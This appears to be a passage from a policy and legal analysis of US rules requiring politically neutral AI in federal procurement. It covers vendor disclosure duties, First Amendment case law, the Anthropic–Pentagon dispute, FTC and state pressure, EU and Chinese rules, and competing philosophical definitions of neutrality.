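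A vendor may also have to report any training done outside the United States and any change it made to comply with a regulation from a government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". That wording covers American states as well as foreign countries, and Kraus (2025) reads it the same way in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump’s ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order*.

This item is hard for companies that resell other developers' models. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause* (2026) reports that GSA's June draft would have made contractors disclose such changes within 30 days of an award. In the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), contractors objected that model providers typically do not share this information with their customers. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and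 Microsoft, wanted GSA to drop the duty or, failing that, limit it to systems that a company had specially modified at a non-US government's request and that differed materially from its standard product. Under that limit, a developer that changed its single worldwide model to satisfy a European rule would have nothing to report, because the changed model would be its standard product.

Under the memo, the agency can ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, such as tests that use paired prompts. It can also ask for scores that compare how the model performs on ambiguous and straightforward questions, sometimes in several languages.

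The items on customer controls cover product features, such as settings that let the agency add its own instructions or filters, tools for comparing answers or models, and citations of sources. These settings let an agency make some of the political choices itself and take responsibility for them. A vendor that did not develop the model may also have to disclose whatever it added, such as its own system prompt, filters or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples).

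Neither list directly covers the politics of the training data. This is a considerable omission because Ceron and colleagues found that models' policy positions closely matched those in their training data. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that buyers need to know how developers sourced their data, because a model that learns mostly from polarized sources will give polarized answers. Energy's clause comes a little closer by requiring a description of "data characteristics where reasonably knowable".

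### A file for a benefits chatbot

Suppose an integrator sells a federal agency a chatbot that tells the public which benefits they may qualify for and how to apply. The chatbot runs on another company's model, which the integrator has not retrained. The integrator has written a system prompt, added a filter and connected the chatbot to the agency's web pages. Most questions will be about forms and deadlines, but some people will ask whether work requirements are fair, or whether immigrants receive too much. Because the chatbot serves the public, the agency asks for everything on both lists.

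| Item | What the integrator can write | What only the model's developer can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Rules for this chatbot | Rules for the underlying model |
| Cards | A card on the chatbot's purpose, limits, model version and searched documents | Training summary, known risks and test scores of the model |
| User resources | Help page for the public, guide for agency staff | Technical guide to the model |
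| Feedback channel | An inbox and a process for handling reports | A route for reporting faults in the model itself |
| Training steps | A statement that it did no further training | Everything done in pre-training and post-training, and in which countries |
| System prompts | Its own prompt, in full | Any standing instructions the developer adds |
| Filters | Its own filter and what it blocks | Restrictions in the model or the hosting service |
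| Red teaming | Attempts to provoke biased answers from the finished chatbot | Attempts on the model alone |
| Changes for other governments | Changes to the chatbot, for example for a state customer | Changes to the model |
| Bias results | Paired prompts about benefits, put to the finished chatbot | Tests of the model over many political topics |
| Customer controls | Settings, logs and links to sources | Controls that the developer makes available |
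| Third-party modifications | A full list of its own additions | Nothing |

The integrator can write something for every row, and its prompt and its own bias results are probably the most informative documents in the file. For example, an official can read and object to a prompt instruction to explain a work requirement, set out the main arguments about it on request and give no opinion. The prompt may also need to specify a term for people who are not citizens. Federal benefits law often uses "alien", many agencies have at times preferred "noncitizen", and either word will strike some users as political. If the integrator picks one deliberately, it should disclose the choice and the reason in the file and on the chatbot's help page.

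The right-hand column is harder to fill because the integrator has to ask the developer for anything that isn't already public, and the developer may refuse. Crowell & Moring advise vendors to review their reseller and integrator agreements with these requirements in mind. It is best to negotiate a right to the documents before bidding. An attachment to the Pentagon's October guidance, which Harper quotes, repeats M-26-04's warning that sellers further from the developer generally have less information.

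When the developer refuses, the integrator should record what it asked for, when, and what answer it got. If it doesn't know whether the developer changed the model for other governments, it should write "unknown" rather than "none". Admitting the gap is safer than guessing, since Crowell & Moring warn of liability under the False Claims Act, which penalizes false statements made to obtain federal money. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA to protect contractors from liability when they fail to comply because a model provider refuses to disclose information.

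The Business Software Alliance made a broader request: that GSA accept a contractor's reasonable reliance on existing paperwork unless the contractor actually knew of a breach. Its list of acceptable paperwork included federal cloud-security authorizations and SOC 2 reports, in which auditors assess a company's controls in areas such as security and privacy. These may be good evidence that a supplier protects government data, but they would not help an agency judge whether a chatbot treats arguments about work requirements evenly.

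The Department of Energy requires more from the same integrator. If asked, the contractor must explain how its modifications are "reasonably expected to affect behavior, bias, or risk profile", not just list them. The department also requires advance notice of changes likely to affect neutrality, and M-26-04 tells agencies to consider asking for updated disclosures when vendors add AI features. The integrator should therefore date each document and tie it to a model version, or the file may soon describe a product the public no longer uses.

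### What the main developers publish

Crowell & Moring noted that many developers already publish at least some of this information. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are the kind of specification that section 4(a)(ii) mentions, and an integrator can attach them. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, and OpenAI described its own test of political bias in ChatGPT that October.

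Anthropic has published a good deal about how Claude handles politics. According to Fortune (2025), the company added guidelines to Claude's system prompt on avoiding unsolicited political opinions and using neutral terminology. It has also shared character traits it uses to train Claude, and has reported a political bias assessment for each model since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025. A system card from June 2026 has a section of about two pages on political bias and even-handedness.

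Anthropic also produced some of the published scores for other companies' models. Fortune reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent for even-handedness in Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation, compared with 97 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 89 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. An integrator using one of the other models could have put that score in its file, although a competitor of the model's developer had produced it. All five models are now out of date, and their scores do not apply to their successors.

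It also doesn't carry over to a product built on the model. The benefits chatbot has its own prompt and draws on the agency's pages, and either could change its political answers. A prompt that a developer publishes for its own consumer chatbot may not apply when an integrator runs the same model with different instructions.

Training data is the largest gap. Ceron and colleagues could count left- and right-leaning documents because the developers of the models they studied had published their data. GSA's term for such a model is "fully open", which according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* requires public training data and code as well as weights. An open-weight model comes without the data and code, so a buyer can run it but cannot inspect what it was trained on. Even the company selling a model may not know its full history. The Business Software Alliance told GSA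 that developers routinely fine-tune existing models or distill them into smaller ones, and that the standard documentation often leaves out the original model.

### Judging a model from its documents

When the designer discloses a model's instructions, the agency buying it makes the political judgment about whether they are acceptable. This fits the order, which directs OMB to leave vendors room for different approaches, and it means the government does not have to write one approved answer on taxes for every model. The Business Software Alliance wanted to go further and make agencies, not contractors, ultimately responsible for applying the principles to the models that agencies operate. It considered documentation sufficient to explain who is responsible for what.

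But the maker of the tax chatbot with the unplanned slant could publish every instruction it wrote without revealing that slant. A more elaborate prompt might even mislead the buyer, who could read an instruction to be balanced and assume that the model follows it.

Few buyers are equipped to read what vendors disclose. The card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of an earlier release, criticized Anthropic for having "buried" in the card an important disclosure about a safeguard that affected 0.03 percent of queries. A contracting officer with a dozen other purchases to manage is much less likely than a reviewer to find such a passage, or to know whether two pages of even-handedness results are reassuring.

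Even an official who understands the file has to decide what "neutral" means. The Lawfare article reports that a coalition of civil society groups, including the author's, warned OMB that buying or deploying Grok violates the White House's requirement that AI be neutral and objective. Publishing more documents about Grok would inform that dispute, but OMB would still have to decide how much slant is too much.

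The reply is that disclosure at least exposes intentional instructions, which the order forbids developers to hide. Someone who reads that Claude should use neutral terminology doesn't need statistics to ask Anthropic which terms it considers neutral. Publishing instructions also discourages the crudest ones, since few companies would want to defend telling a model to favour one party.

Disclosure can reveal an intended slant only if the disclosed documents record it. If buyers ask for prompts but never for the guidelines that human raters follow, a developer who wants to hide a slant has a reason to put it in the guidelines. "Specifications" in section 4(a)(ii) is broad enough to include rater guidelines, but neither of M-26-04's lists names them. The longer list only gives examples, so an agency can still request them. To detect a slant that nobody intended, the agency will need test results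 from the product it is buying.

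## Whether government may set the standard, and what happens when laws conflict

A developer that objects to the government's terms can decline to sell to it. Whether a court would strike the terms down depends on the First Amendment, which tightly limits government control of private speech but gives government much more freedom to choose what it buys. No court appears to have ruled on Executive Order 14319, so both sides argue from cases about clinics, charities, insurers and social networks.

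### The government as a customer

The government's best argument starts from *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court upheld a rule barring projects that received federal family-planning money from counseling patients about abortion or referring them for one. The Court reasoned that Congress could fund one service without funding its alternative, and that doctors remained free to discuss abortion outside the project. This reasoning fits a federal chatbot fairly well, because the agency is buying a tool for its own work and the chatbot's answers to the public are the agency's own speech. A benefits office may keep arguments for higher taxes out of its leaflets, and it is hard to see why it could not keep them out of its chatbot's answers.

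Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three advocacy groups that oppose government control of AI speech, conceded that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys.

The critics' strongest precedent is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had offered money for fighting HIV/AIDS abroad only to organizations that adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the condition because it also controlled what the organizations said outside the federally funded work. The government may therefore define the work it pays for, but may not use the payment to control speech outside that work.

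Which case the order resembles depends largely on how developers build their products. Most sell the same model to agencies, businesses and the public. Post-training changes the model's weights, so a developer that retrains this model to satisfy an agency also changes the answers everyone else gets. The order's wording helps the critics, because it tells agencies to buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles, which covers how a company makes its model as well as what the agency receives.

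The government can reply that vendors are free to make a separate federal version. In the Alliance case, the Court explained that separate affiliates can make a funding condition constitutional if they leave an organization free to speak elsewhere, and a separate model would arguably do the same. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users with different safeguards from the commercial Claude. However, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial model in 2025, so agencies also buy the same product as other customers.

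A separate system prompt costs little, but separate post-training and testing may cost more than a small developer can earn from federal sales. A stricter clause therefore creates more legal risk for the government. A contractor that only has to make reasonable efforts can adjust the prompt for one customer. But the Department of Energy's contractors must ensure neutral default answers, and if a prompt does not achieve that, they may have to retrain the model they sell to everyone.

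### Whether a model's answers are speech

The critics' argument also assumes that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices, and *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives that assumption good support. Florida and Texas had restricted how social networks could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority said that choosing and arranging other people's posts is expression, and that government may not "un-bias" what it thinks is biased. Public Knowledge and its partners argue that developers make similar choices when they decide what to train a model on and how it should behave.

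The comparison isn't exact. The *Moody* majority did not rule on feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a platform that leaves decisions to AI is still expressing anything. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

These doubts matter most for an unplanned slant, which expresses nobody's view, and much less when a developer deliberately writes a political judgment into its model. The order bans these deliberate judgments, so it restricts the design choices with the strongest claim to protection. Energy's test of results also covers accidental slant, where the claim is weaker, though a contractor still has to make editorial choices to correct it.

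### Naming one ideology

The order requires neutrality but gives DEI as its only example of a dogma. CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) told GSA that it is contradictory to require unbiased AI while listing particular viewpoints as disfavoured. Courts are usually very hostile to rules that single out a viewpoint.

As a customer, the government may have preferences. In *Rust*, the Court let it favour childbirth over abortion. The government can also argue that DEI is one example and that a model built to promote the opposite dogma would break the same rule. Even so, its spending power has some limit. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Court upheld a law telling officials to consider decency when awarding arts grants, but warned that subsidies may not aim at suppressing dangerous ideas. An official who rejected a model for explaining systemic racism,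 and accepted one that explained only the objections to the concept, would come close to doing that.

Naming a specific ideology probably does not invalidate the order as a rule for federal purchases. The naming would be a more serious legal problem if agencies used the order to change what companies sell to the public, because it would be evidence of which opinions the government wanted to suppress. Public Knowledge and its partners make the same distinction, calling the list "blatant" viewpoint discrimination once the government extends it to the private market.

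### Punishment and threats

A lawful buying standard also does not let officials punish a company for its opinions. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a trash hauler said a Kansas county had ended his contract because he criticized its commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, though courts must weigh the government's interests as a customer. The Court left open whether bidders for new contracts have the same protection, so a developer may have a weaker claim when an agency chooses a competitor.

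In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with it, offering to overlook unrelated violations if they did. The Court ruled unanimously that officials may criticize speech they dislike but may not coerce private companies into suppressing it.

An agency that rejects a model because of its political answers is probably acting as a customer. If an official made the contract conditional on changes to the company's public chatbot, *Vullo* and the Alliance case would both help the company. Vague standards make such a threat harder to prove because they let officials apply pressure without stating a demand. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, warned that undefined government benchmarks could push developers to change their models to suit one administration.

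### The Anthropic case

Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration was over military use and had little to do with how Claude answers political questions, although President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Trump then told every agency to stop using the company's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

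FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) explains that the Pentagon applied that label under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one of the designations. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor, but found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. She cited the insults about ideology as part of the evidence of motive. She also held that a government-wide ban and a boycott by defence contractors went well beyond a customer's decision to end a contract.

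Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a D.C. appeals court upheld the other designation on September 25. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the vote was 2-1, and the majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had apparently not answered by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree.

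The appeals court's distinction could help the government against a developer that refuses a neutrality clause, since the government could say it acted because of the refusal and not the developer's politics. But the term Anthropic refused was about what the military could do with Claude, while a neutrality clause controls what the model says. A court would therefore still have to decide whether the government may impose such a clause.

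### Pressure on companies that sell nothing to government

In July 2025, shortly before Trump signed the order, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with claims of deceptive business practices. He objected to how their chatbots ranked the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. His office called the answers deeply misleading because ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini ranked Trump last despite his pro-Israel policies. It also accused Microsoft's Copilot of giving a misleading answer, but did not list Copilot among the chatbots that ranked him last.

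The legal theory is weak because a ranking like this is an opinion. Records can show whether Trump moved the US embassy to Jerusalem, but not how heavily to weigh that against other conduct. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* pointed out that while Representative Jim Jordan was pursuing technology companies for disadvantaging right-wing views, Bailey was in effect complaining that chatbots did not censor enough about Trump. No lawsuit or settlement appears to have followed. A letter from a state attorney general can still lead a company to change an answer, and unlike a federal contract, it gives the company nothing in return.

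The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed a broader version of the same theory. Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, directed the agency to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) voted 2-0 to seek comments on a draft, and the comment period closed on July 31. It does not seem to have adopted a final version.

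In the draft, the FTC argues that AI companies have told customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their products aim at accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its model toward an ideological goal may be deceiving them. According to *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the FTC would not treat ordinary errors caused by technical limits as deception. Its example of a violation is a company that trains a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" in the facts. Companies that only fine-tune or deploy someone else's model could also face enforcement.

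A developer could avoid liability by disclosing, as it can under Executive Order 14319, but the FTC wants the disclosure to be prominent and persistent enough to change what customers expect, so a line in the terms of service may not be enough. The developer could therefore satisfy a federal buyer with a document in the contract file and still face a complaint about its consumer product.

The FTC will probably argue that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. This argument is strong if a company advertises its chatbot as having no political agenda while a hidden prompt favours a party. It is weaker when the FTC infers a promise of accuracy and then decides which answers were accurate. Public Knowledge and its partners ask how people would react if an agency made newspapers either change their editorial practices or carry a warning that they put ideology above truth.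 They add that a later commission could use the same power over answers about vaccines or climate science.

The FTC claims that federal law impliedly overrides state laws where they conflict with the federal ban on deception. Courts usually find such a conflict when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs the federal one. The International Center for Law & Economics told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to comply with both state and federal law. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* argues that the draft makes no meaningful case for overriding state laws. Even a final statement would only describe how the FTC intends to enforce existing law, so companies still have to follow state rules unless a court or Congress says otherwise.

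### Discrimination law

The FTC's main target is Colorado. The state's original AI law required companies to avoid outputs that could have a disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages one group more than others even though it formally treats everyone alike. Colorado had already repealed those rules when the FTC criticized them, Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The FTC also objects to the replacement because it may make AI companies liable when their customers use a product in a discriminatory way. The agency worries that companies will quietly alter outputs to reduce that risk. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that complying with a state law would not excuse a company for deceptively steering outputs.

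The conflict is narrower than it looks because discrimination laws mostly cover decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, while the dispute about ideological neutrality is mostly about a model's answers to questions. For example, a company can check whether its hiring tool rejects qualified older applicants without building a position on DEI into the model.

Federal law also requires some of this work. *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), comments from a group of civil rights organizations, notes that Congress wrote disparate impact into law. The administration has cut back enforcement, but it cannot repeal a statute. The organizations argue that a model designed to ignore race or disability where the law requires attention to them may violate federal law, and they wanted GSA to replace the neutrality provision with a duty to comply with civil rights statutes.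 Their proposal would have given contractors more definite rules for hiring or lending tools, but no guidance on how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

Reducing a disparity by adding points to one racial group's scores would probably conflict with the order, and a 1991 federal statute forbids employers to adjust employment test scores by race. It is usually safer to remove a criterion that produces the disparity without predicting performance, such as an unexplained penalty for time out of work. This makes the tool more accurate and can reduce the disparity.

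### Europe and China

European law does not prescribe a political viewpoint either. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, including many hiring tools, to examine their data for bias. An amendment postponed those duties until December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections and civic debate. A company might reduce those risks by filtering election falsehoods, and an American official might regard the filter as ideological. The company would then have to explain what it blocks and why, which is easier if the filter targets specific false claims, such as a wrong polling date, and leaves opinions alone.

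The civil rights organizations identified a more indirect conflict. If vendors must report changes made for foreign regulators, some may remove protections against discrimination to have less to report. The organizations asked GSA to exempt such protections from disclosure, although that would also prevent an agency from judging the protections for itself.

China prescribes an ideology. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They also ban content that incites people to subvert the state or split the country. China's cybersecurity standards committee turned these duties into a test in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

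The 2024 document lists 31 risks, starting with violations of core socialist values. Providers must write at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 of them, and 90 percent of its answers must pass. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it gets from a set that it should refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent from another set. This second set includes questions about China's political system, beliefs and history, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse all questions about politics. Reviewers also sample at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 96 percent must be acceptable.

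Chinese developers know much more about what is required of them than American contractors do, because Chinese officials have already decided what kinds of political content are acceptable. An American agency could remove much of the vagueness vendors complain about by writing an equally detailed test, but it would then have to decide which answers about tariffs or systemic racism pass. Those decisions would be just as political whatever the number of questions or the pass mark.

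A model trained to pass the Chinese test would have trouble meeting the American order, since its developer would have deliberately built in an ideology. This matters to integrators that build on Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, even if they sell nothing in China, because changing the system prompt may not undo what the developer trained into the weights.

### Building one product for several jurisdictions

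Suppose a company sells an assistant that ranks job applications and answers employees' questions. Its customers are a federal agency, a Colorado employer and a German bank. The company should first separate the two functions. Otherwise, an instruction written to satisfy Colorado's hiring rules might affect what the assistant tells a federal employee about affirmative action. The company then needs to test the ranking tool for unequal results, measured against the discrimination law that applies to each customer. The question-answering tool can use one political default everywhere, which the company tests with paired prompts.

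When a customer needs different behaviour, the company should change that customer's system prompt, filters or document sources if that is enough, and leave the shared weights alone. It can then show the federal agency which instructions apply to the agency's version, and remove a local rule if the law changes. This also limits how much one government's demands affect other customers. If only retraining can achieve the change, the company needs a separate model version with its own tests, and has to decide whether the customer is worth the expense.

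Users should see a short explanation wherever a legal requirement changes the result they would expect. Arnold & Porter doubts that a general statement about complying with applicable law, including discrimination law, would satisfy the FTC. A recruiter would learn much more from a note saying that the ranking tool ignores gaps in employment and why. The company should also claim only what its tests support and avoid advertising the assistant as "unbiased", because the FTC's theory depends on what customers have been led to expect.

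A common design is less workable in China. A company could offer a separate model there, built and tested to Chinese requirements, or stay out of the market. If the Chinese model shared weights with the federal version, the company would find it difficult to show that none of the ideology China requires had carried over.

Officials may also ask for changes informally. The company should record who asked, what they wanted, whether they mentioned a contract or an investigation, and what it did in response. If the request came with a threat, the record would be important evidence in a case like *Vullo*. If the company agreed with the criticism and changed the model for its own reasons, the record would help show that too.

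## Why neutrality has no single definition

An official and a developer can both want a neutral chatbot and still disagree about how it should answer, because "neutral" has at least four meanings. A developer is neutral in intention if it doesn't deliberately favour any side, and neutral in procedure if it applies the same rule to every side. An answer is neutral in effect if no side gains from it, and neutral in position if it falls midway between the parties. Executive Order 14319 requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" without specifying which meaning applies, although its ban on judgments that developers "intentionally encode" suggests neutrality in intention.

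### Justification and effect

Political philosophers have long debated whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. They usually distinguish neutrality of justification from neutrality of effect. Under Patten's definitions in *Liberal Neutrality*, a state violates neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for a policy is a judgment about the value of a particular way of life. It violates neutrality of effect when the policy makes one way of life more successful, compared with some baseline, and no other policy offsets the gain.

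Patten finds both definitions unsatisfactory. Neutrality of intention is too lenient. Legislators might make the majority's religion official because they expect this to strengthen respect for the state, with no view on whether the religion is true. Their reason favours no faith, but most people would not call the policy neutral. Hardly any policy meets the standard of neutrality of effect, since even basic freedoms make it harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to keep their followers.

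Patten's alternative, neutrality of treatment, compares what the state does for each side. A town that lets any team book its field treats softball and cricket players equally, even if there are too few cricketers for a match. Neutrality of treatment is close to neutrality of procedure. Gaus, in an essay also called *Liberal Neutrality*, warns that interpretations of neutrality vary far more than most analyses recognize.

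It is more practical to judge justifications than private aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that officials' aims are not always visible and may be mixed, whereas anyone can examine the reasons they give in public. The same is true of developers. But a developer, like the legislators with their official religion, can give a neutral reason for a slanted rule, for example by excluding one party's favourite news outlets in the name of safety.

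### One question about voter identification

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether laws requiring voters to show identification are justified. Supporters argue that these laws prevent fraud and give people confidence in elections. Opponents argue that they stop eligible citizens who lack the right documents from voting.

Neutrality of intention allows the chatbot to give a verdict. A developer might train it to weigh the arguments and report its conclusion, whatever that is. If the chatbot then answers that the laws are unjustified, the developer has not deliberately favoured either side, but supporters of the laws will reasonably see the answer as partisan.

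A developer that wants neutrality of procedure would more likely withhold the verdict and treat the two cases alike, but it still has to decide what to keep equal. It could give each side a hundred words, or hold every claim to the same standard of evidence, which might leave one side with three claims and the other with one. Both rules apply equally to each side, but they would produce very different answers.

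To be neutral in effect, the answer must not help either side. If most readers had never thought about citizens without documents, even a balanced summary might turn some of them against the laws. The chatbot would then have to play down that argument or strengthen the one for the laws. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls a machine that never persuades anyone pathological, because it would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind.

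A chatbot that is neutral in position would recommend a compromise, perhaps requiring voters to show identification but having the state issue it for free. That may be good policy, but it is still a political position, and people on both sides oppose it. The midpoint also depends on whether the developer measures it between party leaders, between the parties' voters or across several democracies. If one party adopted a more extreme demand, the midpoint would move even if the evidence stayed the same.

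### The choices in every answer

Even a chatbot that only describes the debate over voter identification laws has to choose what to call them and which side's case to present first. "Election integrity laws" reflects the supporters' view, and "voter suppression laws" reflects the opponents'. "Voter identification laws" is better, but not every dispute has a term that both sides can tolerate, though most do. A developer can randomize the order of the arguments so that neither side benefits overall, but each user still sees one side first.

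The chatbot also has to leave things out, because an answer that included everything would be too long for most people to read. It could mention opinion polls, the cost of obtaining documents, the history of racial barriers to voting, or the rules in other countries. All are relevant, and most help one side more than the other.

A definition of neutrality must also specify which positions count as sides. On voter identification, for example, some people want fingerprint checks at polling stations, and others want no checks at all. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing positions by how many people hold them. If an answer has room for three positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least a third of the population would have its view represented. This replaces a judgment about which views are plausible with a count of people, but somebody still has to choose the population and the number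 of positions.

Written definitions tend to combine several of these demands. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used LLMs to judge encyclopedia articles and gave them an eight-part definition of neutrality, which included presenting significant viewpoints proportionally, keeping an even tone and not exaggerating fringe views. An article that gave most of its space to a widely held view would be proportional, but a reader who expected equal space would call it slanted. When the researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, 86 percent of the ratings stayed the same. The LLMs could apparently judge neutrality without the definition, which suggests either that common usage settles many ordinary cases or that the models made little use of the definition when they had it.

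### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be completely neutral. They write that it is impossible to avoid taking some kind of position on a political topic, and that the ideal of neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance and civility. In their view, moderate positions are political too, and silence favours whichever side is already stronger. They add that nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's true intent is hidden.

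Technical obstacles also make neutrality hard to achieve. People with political leanings write the training data and rate the models' answers. LLM output is partly random, so a model that is neutral on average may still give a particular user a slanted answer.

Most of these points count against only one meaning of neutrality. The point about moderates rules out neutrality of position, but it does not apply to a chatbot that explains the dispute over voter identification without proposing a compromise. The point about silence, which concerns effects, is persuasive when a powerful country attacks a weak one and others stand by, but much less so when a chatbot declines to give an opinion that users can easily find elsewhere. Neutrality may also be possible even when it is hard to confirm. Experiments can estimate how answers change readers' views, and courts infer intent from conduct, as Judge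 Lin did in Anthropic's lawsuit.

Patten accepts that neutrality rests on values but denies that this is a problem, because people often have non-neutral reasons for staying neutral in a particular dispute. The United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden. Similarly, a developer may treat both parties alike because it values users' freedom to make up their own minds. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutrality, Political* suggests that liberals could accept that their neutrality is superficial compared with their deeper commitments.

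Fisher and colleagues concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept that it depends on values such as tolerance. Their argument is therefore strongest against neutrality toward all values, which is more than the order requires. The technical obstacles are harder to dismiss, but they concern how close a developer can get to neutrality.

Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, and they propose eight techniques for doing so. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Balint (2015), in *Identity Claims*, similarly calls state neutrality "unrealisable yet still action-guiding". People can see that a chatbot that volunteers that voter identification laws are racist, or that only cheats oppose them, is less neutral than one that fairly sets out both cases, even without a perfectly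 neutral chatbot for comparison.

Two systems are harder to rank when they fail in different ways. One might give both sides equal space but use the opponents' vocabulary, while another uses neutral terms but gives supporters twice the space. People who disagree about which fault is worse will rank the systems differently. Still, they may agree more often than the philosophical arguments suggest. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, had two experts judge about 160 answers using a flowchart that ended in a verdict on "approximate neutrality". Their agreement was 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and 0.65 on which way the slanted answers leaned. Because both experts followed the same flowchart, these scores show that people can apply a definition consistently, but not that the definition is right. The researchers,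 who include Fisher, acknowledge that a different panel might have set different standards.

Stray and colleagues define neutrality by how much people on each side of an issue approve of each answer. They discard any answer if another one pleases one side more without pleasing the other side less. Among the answers that remain, the neutral one has the smallest gap between the two sides' approval scores. Without the discarding step, an answer that everyone hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

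A study tested this definition with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, scoring approval from 0 to 1. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. Answers written with one short paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 among people on the conservative side and 0.69 among those on the liberal side. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant complained about an answer on school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side.

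### When the evidence favours one party

Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues that depend on values, and they acknowledge that approval is not the same as truth. The order's two principles are most likely to conflict over facts, because an accurate answer can hurt one party's case. Good evidence about voter identification laws, for example, would weaken the supporters' main argument if it showed that the laws prevented almost no fraud, or the opponents' if it showed that they kept almost nobody from voting.

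Whether such an answer breaks the neutrality principle depends on what neutrality means. The developer was neutral in intention, because it did not set out to help a party, and neutral in procedure in the sense that it used one standard of evidence for both. But the answer helps one side and is not midway between them. The two principles are therefore compatible if officials understand neutrality as an equal standard of evidence, and they conflict if officials expect equal results or equal space. The equal standard also fits *ConsistencyAI* (2025), which interprets the order's truth-seeking principle to mean that factual answers should be the same whoever asks.

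Even if everyone agreed on how much fraud the laws prevented and how many voters they turned away, people could disagree about whether the laws are justified because they weigh those effects differently. A chatbot can state the findings plainly and leave that judgment open.

Neutrality is harder to agree on when the parties distrust each other's sources. Stray and colleagues suspect that most disputes of fact are about which sources to believe and how to interpret them. They expect that seeking approval from both sides would make models more accurate, because people will object to misleading arguments. They have not tested this, and people may also object to accurate arguments they dislike.

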